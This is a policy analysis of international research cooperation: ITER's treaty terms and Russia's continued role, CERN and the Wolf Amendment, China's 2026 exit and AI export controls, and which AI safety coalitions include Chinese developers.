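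The two sides of the Cold War had something to offer each other in fusion research. Soviet physicists assembled the first tokamak in 1954 at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, according to ITER. The main nuclear powers declassified this kind of fusion research in 1958 because it was very difficult and had little use in weapons. ITER followed the 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceWar. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community began designing the machine together, and Russia later took the Soviet Union's place.

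The United States left ITER in 1999, after Congress stopped funding the project, which it considered too expensive and technically doubtful. The remaining members redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much. In 2003 the United States returned, and China and South Korea joined. The United States, Japan and South Korea preferred a site in Japan, while Europe, China and Russia preferred Cadarache in France. They settled on France in June 2005, after Europe offered Japan some of its manufacturing contracts, support for a Japanese director-general and money for research facilities in Japan. India joined that December.

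ITER's seven members signed a treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006. Europe belongs as a single member through Euratom, the EU's nuclear research body. According to ITER (2026), Europe pays almost half the construction cost as host, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States split the rest equally, at about 9 per cent each.

### How the 2006 agreement ties members together

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), which took effect in October 2007, sets out the members' obligations. ITER's members are governments, and some of them expected to remain rivals for the treaty's whole 35-year term. Much of the agreement deals with this problem, which SEMATECH and EUV LLC never faced because their members were all companies from friendly countries.

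Under Article 8, members can contribute components, materials and staff as well as money. In practice, they provide most of the reactor in kind. Each member has a domestic agency that orders its parts, usually from its own industry, and ships them to France. Governments like this arrangement because they spend the money at home and their companies learn to make difficult equipment. The arrangement also makes each member hard to remove, because the others would have to find a new manufacturer for parts that may take years to build.

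This arrangement is also the one that most clearly raises cost. Several countries have set up production lines for similar components, and parts from different factories must fit together almost perfectly. Europe and South Korea, for example, divided production of the nine sectors of the reactor's steel vacuum chamber. The edges of some delivered sectors did not match the design closely enough for the planned welding, so engineers had to repair them. A single buyer could have ordered all nine from one supplier, but it would then have relied on that supplier alone.

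The voting rules protect members from decisions they could not accept. A council with up to four representatives from each member must agree unanimously on the total budget, changes to the cost shares, the choice of director-general, new members and treaty amendments. On most other matters, the members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted by contribution. Europe must also consent to decisions on nuclear safety. The unanimity rule lets any member, including China or Russia, block changes to the project's basic terms, but it also makes it slow to fix a budget or a rule that has stopped working.

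Members have a strong incentive to stay because of what they may learn. Suppose a Korean company invents a new welding method while making its part of the vacuum chamber. The company can own the patent, but South Korea must give the other members a free and irrevocable licence to use the method in publicly funded fusion research, so a Chinese state laboratory could use it. For commercial fusion, South Korea would have to offer China a licence on terms at least as good as it gave anyone else, and China could pass the rights on to its own companies. If the Korean company had instead relied on a trade secret it already owned, ITER could use the secret to build and repair the reactor, but South Korea would only have to make its best efforts to sell China a licence or the finished part.

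Under the ITER agreement, a member that pays 9 per cent of the construction cost gets research rights to nearly everything the others invent for the machine. In economists' terms for research joint ventures, the spillover rate between members is close to 1 for new inventions, though it is lower for older secrets. The CHIPS research programmes, by contrast, forbid participants to give Chinese organisations any non-public results.

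Under Article 20, members may use materials, equipment and technology from the project only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass them to outsiders for weapons or other military uses. These limits do not cover technology that a member developed independently, and the agreement does not provide for inspections. A cautious government probably cares more about another provision of the article, which allows every member to refuse a transfer that would break its own export-control laws. The United States can therefore remain in ITER without promising China anything that US law forbids. The treaty does not specify what happens if the reactor needs an item that a member refuses to transfer.

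Since 2017, any member except Europe, the host, has been able to withdraw from ITER. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year. Leaving saves a member little money, because it must still pay its share of the construction cost and, if the reactor is already operating, help pay for dismantling it. The licences it has granted and received stay in force.

The ITER treaty has no procedure for expelling or suspending a member. The other members could add one only by amendment, which every member would have to accept, including the one they wanted to expel. They also have few means of making a member pay, because disputes go to consultation and mediation, and to arbitration only if both sides agree. The United States fell behind on its cash contributions in the late 2010s and kept its seat.

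### Russia after 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it still owed ITER some essential equipment, including a 200-tonne magnet coil nine metres wide. The coil was made in St Petersburg under the supervision of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. ITER was technically exempt from the sanctions on Russia (Research Professional News, *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*), so the early difficulty was mainly transporting the parts. In July a finance official at Europe's domestic agency warned that limits on Russian ships in European ports would "most likely" delay the project (Science|Business, *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia*, 2022). The coil left for France on 1 November (Euronews, *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France*, 2022).

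Russia has continued to take part in ITER. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, which summarises a 2026 Euronews report, lists switchgear, power connections and equipment to protect the superconducting magnets among the items Russia makes. Russian engineers also work beside Europeans at the site. Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026) gives a total of 25 systems from more than 50 Russian institutes and companies, and describes the deliveries as punctual. Sputnik is Russian state media and has reason to describe them favourably.

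The EU's auditors were less confident and suggested that Russia's role would cause delays and raise costs. ITER disputed this, according to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*. Assembly has since gone faster than planned, which suggests Russian parts are not holding it up now. But the members adopted the current plan after the invasion, so its later dates may already allow for some disruption.

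It is not clear from the public record how Russia has paid its cash contributions since 2022. Harici notes that EU rules otherwise stop Russian money from going to European scientific bodies. This is a smaller problem than it would be in a consortium funded by membership fees, because Russia meets most of its obligations in kind, by paying Russian factories.

European politicians have objected to Russia's membership but have found no way to end it. Teodorescu Måwe (2025), a centre-right member of the European Parliament, called it "deeply problematic" in a question to the European Commission, *Russia’s involvement in ITER*, but conceded that removing one party would endanger the whole project. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, confirmed that Russia could not be excluded, according to the KSE Institute's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*. In a summary carried by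 Ground News (2025), Jørgensen said that only Moscow could decide to leave and described Russia's influence as "minimised".

That description now looks doubtful. In December 2026 the head of the Kurchatov Institute, Mikhail Kovalchuk, announced an agreement for Russians to take several posts in ITER's management, Sputnik reported. Alain Bécoulet, one of ITER's deputy directors-general, was in St Petersburg the same week. Asked there whether the project could continue without Russia, he said no, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). Members outside Europe have shown little public sign of wanting Russia out. The council's June 2026 statement committed all seven members to continue working together and did not mention the war.

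Critics of Russia's membership have a serious security argument. According to *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Rosatom looks after much of Russia's nuclear weapons complex and increasingly supplies conventional weapons, including some in use in Ukraine. Lapenko (2026), in *The unpeaceful atom*, complains that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier of critical components since the invasion. A companion article, European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), warns that some of the technology has military uses and that ITER's legal immunities make sanctions harder to oversee. Russia has clearly gained from membership. Rosatom built a factory at Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductors a year for the project, and Sputnik mentions reports that this new industry was Russia's greatest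 benefit from ITER.

The European Parliament has responded by trying to limit Russia's role without removing it. Its *Discharge 2024* resolution, which approved the accounts of EU research partnerships, calls for strict enforcement of sanctions, including restrictions on buying Russian components for the parts that Europe supplies. That would reduce Europe's purchases from Russia but would not affect Russia's own contributions.

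Russia's continued membership is good evidence that ITER's structure can survive a war between a member and a country that other members are arming. It is much weaker evidence that shared research made anyone more cooperative, because the main reason European officials give for still working with Russia on ITER, while cutting other scientific ties, is that the treaty leaves them no choice.

### Delay and cost

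In 2006 the members expected construction to cost €5 billion over ten years and operation to begin in 2016, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. The European Parliament now gives 2035 for the first plasma, ten years later than the previous plan, and 2059 for the end of the project. The estimate for Europe's contribution alone has risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to the EU auditors' figures in Feore (2026), *Brussels bets on fusion power*. The two cost estimates are not fully comparable because they cover different periods and use different price levels. No reliable total exists because each member pays its own manufacturers. Harici's figure of about €19 billion for the whole project is lower than the estimate for Europe's contribution.

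The ten-year delay to first plasma overstates the loss of research time. The first plasma in the old plan was a brief test of an unfinished machine. The new plan combines several assembly stages so that substantial research can start sooner after the reactor is switched on, as World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains. Experiments with deuterium-tritium fuel have slipped by about four years, from 2035 to 2039.

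Official reviews have named many causes of delay, including the pandemic, misshapen chamber sectors, cracked cooling pipes and a halt to assembly by the French nuclear regulator. None appears to have calculated what share of the delay came from building the reactor in many countries, though a 2013 management assessment criticised the division of responsibility between the central organisation and the domestic agencies. Some of the other problems could have occurred in any large and unusual machine. The National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory that the United States built alone, also opened years late and cost several times its first estimate. Multinational construction probably explains part of ITER's overrun, but nobody can say how much, because there is no single-country ITER to compare it with.

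By November 2025 the project was somewhat ahead of its new schedule and had spent less than planned, according to ITER (2025). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that engineers installed the sixth of nine main reactor modules in July 2026, almost six months early. They installed the seventh in late November, and the last two are due by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

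The longer timetable runs past the end of the treaty. The treaty's 35-year term ends in 2042, and the council can extend it by at most ten years, to 2052. The work is projected to end seven years after that. Members will therefore need an amendment or a new agreement, and Russia and the United States could each veto an amendment. Agreeing on either will be a harder test of their willingness to cooperate than the present treaty, which mostly required them not to leave.

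### CERN's break with Russia and the Wolf Amendment

ITER kept Russia as a member, but CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. CERN's council later decided not to renew their cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. The decision affected about 500 researchers at Russian institutes, although some could continue at CERN by moving to an institution elsewhere. Despite Ukraine's objections, CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow.

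Members of both ITER and CERN disapproved of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and many of the same European governments had a say in both. Unlike at ITER, Russia had never been a full member of CERN, and its agreement had an end date, so CERN could legally end the relationship by letting the agreement expire. Russian groups had built and maintained parts of CERN's detectors, and replacing their contributions took money and expertise, but CERN's accelerator was already working and did not need them for its completion. European governments were therefore willing to exclude Russia where it was legal and the losses were bearable.

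American policy towards China is just as uneven. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, which Congress attaches to NASA's annual budget, has barred the agency from using its funds to work bilaterally with China's government or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can proceed if Congress authorises the work. It can also proceed if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of transferring technology or data with security or economic implications and involves no officials known to have taken part in human rights violations. NASA used certification in 2023 to let researchers it funds apply for Moon samples from China's Chang'e-5 mission.

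The amendment does not apply to ITER, which the United States funds through the Energy Department. It also lets NASA take part in multilateral projects that include China. The security case for caution is stronger in space than in fusion, because rockets and missiles share much of their technology. But the rule also covers subjects such as lunar geology, where leaks would matter little. Whether an American scientist can work with a Chinese colleague can thus depend on which agency pays and how many other countries are involved. The amendment has not kept China from advancing in space. China has built its own space station, which it was already planning before 2011.

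### The conditions that AI does not share

ITER's members agreed to share their inventions when nobody expected to sell fusion power soon. The European Commission's *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025) still argues that development costs are too high for private investors to recover within their usual timelines, and it quotes a forecast that practical use is several decades away. AI developers, by contrast, already compete for paying customers. A safety technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it easier to sell, so a developer has more reason to keep it secret than a fusion laboratory had in 2006.

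Fusion may be about to lose some of this advantage. On a visit to ITER in September 2026, Jørgensen said the EU should be the first to commercialise fusion, according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) made this official policy in December. How open the members remain with each other once their companies are competing to build power stations will be a better guide for AI cooperation than the past twenty years have been.

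AI developers also have no equivalent of ITER's shared reactor. If Russia stopped sending parts, the other members would have an incomplete reactor, and Russia would have paid for something it could not use. Leading American and Chinese AI developers, by contrast, can each train and release models without the other's contribution. A developer that left a safety coalition could keep what it had learned and lose only future access, and the coalition could expel it without halting anyone's work. That would make it easier to admit a Chinese developer on a trial basis, but it would give neither side much reason to keep cooperating during a crisis.

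Finally, ITER's members are bound by a treaty, and their governments can order their own agencies to deliver what it requires. The most advanced AI belongs largely to companies, so governments would have to bind those companies as well as each other. US-China talks on AI have produced no treaty, and negotiating one on ITER's timetable would take too long. Almost 22 years passed between the Geneva summit and the ITER agreement's entry into force, while leading AI developers replace their models within months.

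## China's own restrictions on its AI firms and researchers

American and European authorities set most of the limits described so far, but the Chinese government also controls which citizens may go abroad and which technology and data companies may share there. It tightened its rules on travel and technology in 2026. A safety coalition that admitted Chinese developers could therefore still lose them because of decisions in Beijing. Even if Washington and Brussels dropped every restriction on Chinese participants, they would need their own government's permission for some of what a coalition would ask them to do.

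### What Order No. 841 allows

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued Order No. 841 in July 2026 to regulate how people enter and leave the country. It took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's official announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mostly described safety warnings for travellers and did not mention technology.

The most relevant part for AI researchers is one sentence in Article 4, which appears in full in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). It lets the commerce ministry and other central government departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have violated rules such as those on export control or technology import and export, and the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

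Article 4 also allows exit bans of six months to three years for people who have served detention for border offences and for people whose illegal activities abroad endangered national security and interests. The technology provision has no fixed time limit, as DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* points out.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not use Article 4 against someone merely because of the person's job or employer, and that the order creates no general system of exit approvals. Some press accounts omit the requirement that a person must first have broken a rule. For example, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) describes the order as authorising limits on people who may endanger industrial or technological security, without mentioning this requirement.

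The requirement of a violation gives researchers less protection than it seems. The harm only has to be possible, and the rules on technology are vague enough that a researcher could break one without realising it. The deciding department must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, but Article 6 waives this where notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban imposed to protect technological security could easily fit that exception, so a researcher might learn of it only when trying to leave China.

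Song and Guan cite an even broader clause in an older law, the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which lets State Council departments stop any citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests. The clause does not require a violation, and Order No. 841 leaves it in place. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, made a similar point about vague terms and said that only actual cases would show how Beijing uses its new powers.

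### The reported travel approvals

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China also required leading AI staff at private companies to get approval before they travelled, even if they had broken no rule. They included staff at the technology group Alibaba and at DeepSeek, which develops open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and examine. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips.

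According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a summary of the September report, the limits on staff travel began early in the year, and Beijing plans to extend them to more people. Two of Bloomberg's sources said government departments had already told several specialists to seek approval for relatives' trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's caveats that this is not a blanket travel ban and may not apply to every family.

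These reports all depend on unnamed sources. Neither InternetUA nor 黃 cites a published rule or names anyone whom officials denied approval. The reports are plausible, because China has long restricted foreign travel by heads of state companies, nuclear scientists and some university researchers, though applying such limits to private technology firms would be new. But the reports are much weaker evidence than the text of Order No. 841, and they don't show how many researchers need approval or how often officials withhold it.

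吳's suggestion that the order provided a legal basis for the wider restrictions is doubtful, because the approvals for staff began months before the order took effect and an executive's child has presumably broken no export rule. Officials may be relying on the older law or on pressure through employers. Song and Guan distinguish an employer's internal approval from a formal exit ban, which border officers can enforce only after a government department notifies them.

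A researcher who is refused permission informally may have no decision to appeal against. Workshop organisers abroad would find it hard to tell whether an absent guest had declined or had been unable to get permission. Bloomberg also suggests that the policy may force specialists with international ambitions to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. If many chose to go, the experts still working at Chinese developers would increasingly be people who cannot travel freely.

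### Rules on technology and data

Under China's technology import and export regulations, companies may not export prohibited technology, need a licence to export restricted technology, and may export anything else if they register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. The commerce and science ministries list the prohibited and restricted technologies in a catalogue. In July 2025 they added several battery-making technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* interprets the additions as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in these technologies. The catalogue therefore protects commercial advantages as well as military secrets.

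On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Companies would be banned from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or AI agents built for defence and critical infrastructure. The ban would also cover AI that generates and alters malicious code, according to the ministry's answers in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. They could also need one for models with certain world-leading capabilities or at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters.

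The commerce ministry justifies the AI controls mainly by warning that hostile groups could use AI tools against infrastructure, defence and government systems. It also wants AI to remain under human control. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, gave a more commercial reason in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). He complained that some countries restrict China's research while pressing it to transfer technology, and said the catalogue would stop them from "cherry-picking" the most advanced work. American and European rules similarly mix security and industrial aims.

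The draft is fairly permissive toward open work. It exempts technology that companies have already released as open source or described in academic papers. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it also exempts foreign use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Companies would receive automatic licences to release technology as open source, help set international standards, or do joint research using foreign resources. The draft could therefore be less restrictive on joint research than the CHIPS Act's technology clawback, which makes no exception for open science. But the automatic licences would presumably not cover anything on the prohibited list.

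The ministries took comments until 15 November, but since 16 October companies have already had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. 第一财经's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026) lists the exports covered, including selling technology abroad, licensing it for foreign use and transferring control of its owner to a foreigner. The ministry can add other cases. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and a mistake might count as the violation needed for Article 4 of Order No. 841 to apply.

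DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered by 23 October, according to a state-media account cited in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (财联社, 2026). MiniMax's registration covers some models it had not yet released. The founder of an AI start-up told 财联社 that smaller firms had previously guessed where the limits were and held back abroad to be safe. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state-media account as saying that AI companies can carry on commercialising "as usual".

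The registrations are good evidence that the new system does not block ordinary business, but weak evidence about safety research, because they concern open-source releases and foreign licences rather than unpublished findings. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The October draft is less restrictive than that, at least for models that foreigners use over the internet.

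Separate laws restrict sending data abroad. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it exports "important data". Larger transfers of personal information require an assessment, a standard contract or a certificate. Rules from 2024 exempt data produced through international academic cooperation if the data include neither personal information nor important data. Many test results would qualify, but records of real users' conversations with a model might not.

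The regulator is already investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over such records, according to a Gizmodo report summarised by InternetUA. It suspects them of passing their users' prompts to Claude, Anthropic's model. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic counted more than 23 million such requests from Moonshot between May and July and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. Some contained names, email addresses and company information. The investigation began after Anthropic's report, so an American developer's disclosure got two Chinese rivals investigated at home. Chinese firms may therefore be reluctant to exchange incident reports with American ones if a coalition asks them to.

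### How Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents, moved staff and operations to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. Companies have made such moves, often called "Singapore-washing", to attract foreign capital and customers. Manus might have counted as Singaporean under a test based on registration or place of work, but Beijing continued to treat it as Chinese.

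The Chinese government used several controls at once against Meta's purchase of Manus, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed Door Strategy*. It barred Manus's founders from leaving China and reviewed the purchase as a foreign investment with security implications. It also applied technology export rules to the design of Manus's models and its engineers' know-how, and data rules to the training data. In spring 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind the deal. Officials said the purchase had broken outbound investment laws but did not specify which, The Jerusalem Post reports.

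The founders' exit bans help explain how an order from Beijing could affect a Singapore company's sale to a California one. The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing restricts travel partly to keep control over the people behind a deal when the deal itself is outside its reach. The government undid the Manus purchase without Order No. 841, which came into force months later.

Since 1 July 2026, new outbound investment rules have given Beijing a clearer legal basis for undoing completed overseas deals and reviewing investments for security risks. The Jerusalem Post quotes a provision that bars investors from moving prohibited technology or data abroad by sending technical staff, giving cross-border technical guidance or arranging training there.

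This provision covers investments, so it probably would not apply to a talk at a workshop. It could apply if a safety coalition set up a jointly owned laboratory abroad and, like SEMATECH, asked its members to post engineers there. A Chinese developer that invested in such a laboratory would have to show that its engineers were not taking prohibited technology with them.

Beijing can also restrict which foreign bodies a Chinese developer works with. In August 2026 the commerce ministry put seven US bodies on its Countermeasures List, including technology companies and a non-governmental organisation. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) explains that organisations and individuals in China may not cooperate with bodies on the list. A Chinese developer might therefore have to leave a coalition if another member is listed, much as the US Entity List can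 lead an American firm to avoid a Chinese partner.

Moving the coalition's meetings to China would not necessarily help. Article 5 of Order No. 841 lets officials refuse entry to foreigners on the Countermeasures List. Decrees from April 2026 also allow exit bans on employees of foreign companies involved in enforcing foreign sanctions against China, according to The Jerusalem Post. A company that had dropped a Chinese partner because of US sanctions would have to consider the risk of an exit ban before sending staff to Beijing.

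### An invitation to a closed workshop

Suppose Lin Yue, a fictional researcher at DeepSeek, is invited to a closed safety workshop in Singapore. She wants to present unpublished results on how well an unreleased model finds software vulnerabilities. Her slides also include conversations in which real users asked an earlier model for help with hacking. She may need the following permissions.

| Permission | When she would need it | Evidence for the requirement |
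|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's consent | In any case, because the results are confidential | Ordinary duty to an employer |
| Government approval to travel | If officials have told her or DeepSeek that she must seek it | Unnamed sources |
| Registration with the commerce ministry | If the talk exports a technology on the October draft | Interim rule in force since 16 October 2026 |
| A technology export licence | If the talk exports a restricted technology in the current catalogue, or in the new one once it is final | Published regulations |
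| Clearance to export data | If the conversations contain important data or enough personal information | Published data laws |

Lin's hardest question is whether a talk counts as an export. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether spoken communication, remote access, cloud storage or a portable device could transfer controlled technology, but they do not say which of these would. The interim registration rule seems aimed at sales, licences and takeovers. China's broader technology regulations cover transfers through "economic and technical cooperation", which might include work in a safety coalition.

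Whether she needs a licence probably depends on how much she reveals. If she says only that the model found 40 of 100 planted flaws, her audience learns how capable it is but little about how to build it. Her talk would be most useful if she also showed the instructions, software tools and working methods behind that score, because other developers could then repeat the test. But that version is also the most likely to need a licence, because it would teach them something about finding vulnerabilities with AI, which is on the draft list of restricted technologies.

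Article 3 of Order No. 841 makes whoever writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy and lets officials refuse exit to travellers who give false reasons for their trip. If the organisers described a closed technical session as a general conference to make approval easier, officials could stop Lin at the border.

Lin could present by video to avoid the question of travel, but the questions about technology and data would remain. Deleting the users' conversations would probably deal with the data rules. She could also publish the results first, since the draft exempts published work, but the organisers may have closed the workshop because the results would help attackers. Like the US exemption for fundamental research, the Chinese exemption is least useful for findings too dangerous to publish.

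### Official support for cooperation

The commerce ministry defended its draft controls partly by pointing to its support for cooperation. According to 第一财经's *商务部：中方主张在相互尊重、平等互利基础上，与各国开展人工智能对话合作* (2026), the ministry says China wants to work with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over AI. It also promises members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, extra help with the technology exports they need for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. China intends to give easier access to partners that join its own arrangements, as the EU does with its associated countries.

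This support has had some practical results. In September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue and an incident-communication channel on advanced AI, and a network of Chinese institutes represents the country in international safety discussions. Chinese developers still release open-weight models, which foreign researchers can test without anyone travelling.

The controls and the cooperation are compatible if Beijing's aim is to choose what leaves the country and through whom. Officials can approve the delegates and agenda for a government dialogue, and a developer's published model contains only what the company decided to release. A coalition that invited engineers directly from DeepSeek or Alibaba and asked for unpublished findings would give officials much less control. The coalition would probably be more likely to keep its Chinese members if it sought Beijing's agreement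 first, though officials could then influence which researchers came and what they could discuss.

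## Which AI safety groups include Chinese developers

Beijing's controls affect what a Chinese developer could bring to a safety coalition, but few coalitions have asked one to join. SEMATECH and the CHIPS Act programmes had written rules that excluded foreign or Chinese organisations. The main AI safety groups do not appear to have such rules, and Chinese developers seem to be absent mostly because nobody invited them.

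| Group | Who can join | Chinese participation | Likely reason for absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | None known | Chinese firms uninvited |
| Network of government AI institutes | Governments | Not a founding member | China uninvited |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | AI companies | Zhipu | Unclear for other Chinese firms |
| Paris Call (2026) | Governments and companies | Government did not sign | Unclear |
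| World Digital Technology Academy | Companies and experts | Ant Group, Tencent, Baidu | Does not apply |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments | China is founder and host | Western governments unwilling |
| Pax Silica | Governments | None | China uninvited |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which leading AI developers work together on safety. In mid-2025 its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American companies. An applicant must be able to develop and deploy frontier AI at scale, have a proven commitment to safety and security, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. These criteria do not include nationality or ownership.

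The Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement for membership is looser than the word "frontier" suggests. *Our mission* counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer applying in December 2026 would therefore need a model better than any in wide use by December 2025. The best Chinese models trail the American leaders by months, so their developers should meet this requirement.

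The safety requirement gives the Forum more discretion, because the Forum has to judge what counts as a proven commitment. It could reject a Chinese applicant on that ground without adopting a rule about China. But there is no public sign that a Chinese developer has applied or that the Forum has approached one.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, announced in March 2025, makes an invitation to Chinese developers harder to imagine. Members use it to warn each other about weaknesses in AI systems, threats, and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says that threats can include likely attackers and their methods, and that the capabilities include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously.

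Some of those warnings could be about Chinese developers. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its Claude models named Moonshot and DeepSeek. If Moonshot belonged to the Forum, it might receive a warning about accounts that Anthropic suspected it of using. It would also hear about weaknesses in its competitors' models, perhaps before those companies had fixed them.

Findings about dangerous capabilities are easier to share with a rival than information about attacks. If one developer discovers that models above a certain level can help design a pathogen, every developer close to that level has reason to know, and the first developer can warn them without revealing who has attacked whom. The Forum could in principle separate the two kinds of information. It already publishes some of its general work where Chinese developers can read it, including a May 2026 brief on incident reporting.

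### The government institutes and their Chinese counterpart

In November 2024, governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The institutes are government-backed bodies that work on reducing AI risks, and some of them test models. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

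In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in the China Focus blog's 2026 essay contest, treats the removal of "safety" from the name as part of Washington's shift from managing shared risks to competing over technology. That may be right, but the new name also describes technical work on testing models, which rivals can do together more easily than they can agree on policy.

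China had no equivalent institute when the network began. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched three months later, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit of February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other countries' institutes.

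CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two bodies linked to the industry ministry, and Tsinghua University, which provides the coalition's address and phone number. Singer and colleagues do not mention commercial developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba among its members. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They are well connected to the government, but CnAISDA's own official status is ambiguous.

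Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did not itself test advanced models in 2025. Singer and colleagues suggest that this suited the Chinese government, which could take part in talks abroad without placing new safety requirements on companies at home. Some member organisations did run tests. Between them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) had tested models for political content that the government dislikes and for the ability to help users make dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests was sometimes unclear.

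A network focused on measurement would therefore gain more from working with one of these three than from admitting CnAISDA as a diplomatic representative. Admitting CnAISDA would also raise a familiar problem for Western governments, because one of its members, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry and has an arm that works for the military industry. The EU bans universities under the same ministry from Horizon Europe because of their military ties. An exchange with the Shanghai AI Laboratory alone might be easier to defend.

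CnAISDA arrived too late for China to be a founding member of the network, but that does not explain why China has not joined since. American policy is the more likely obstacle. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told US agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, as China Focus notes, and the network is one such body that the United States helped found. The two governments now communicate mainly through the dialogue they set up in September 2026.

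### Public pledges in Seoul, Beijing and Paris

Chinese developers have found it easier to join public pledges. At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* summarises these as promises to assess risks continuously, set thresholds for acceptable risk and be more transparent. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the original 16.

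Zhipu's signature on the pledge shows that the British and South Korean organisers would accept a Chinese company beside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that the companies could work together. Each signatory promised to manage its own models and publish information about how it did so. None had to send test results or warnings to another signatory, so the American companies gave Zhipu only what they also gave the public. That is probably why the pledge could stay in place after the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025.

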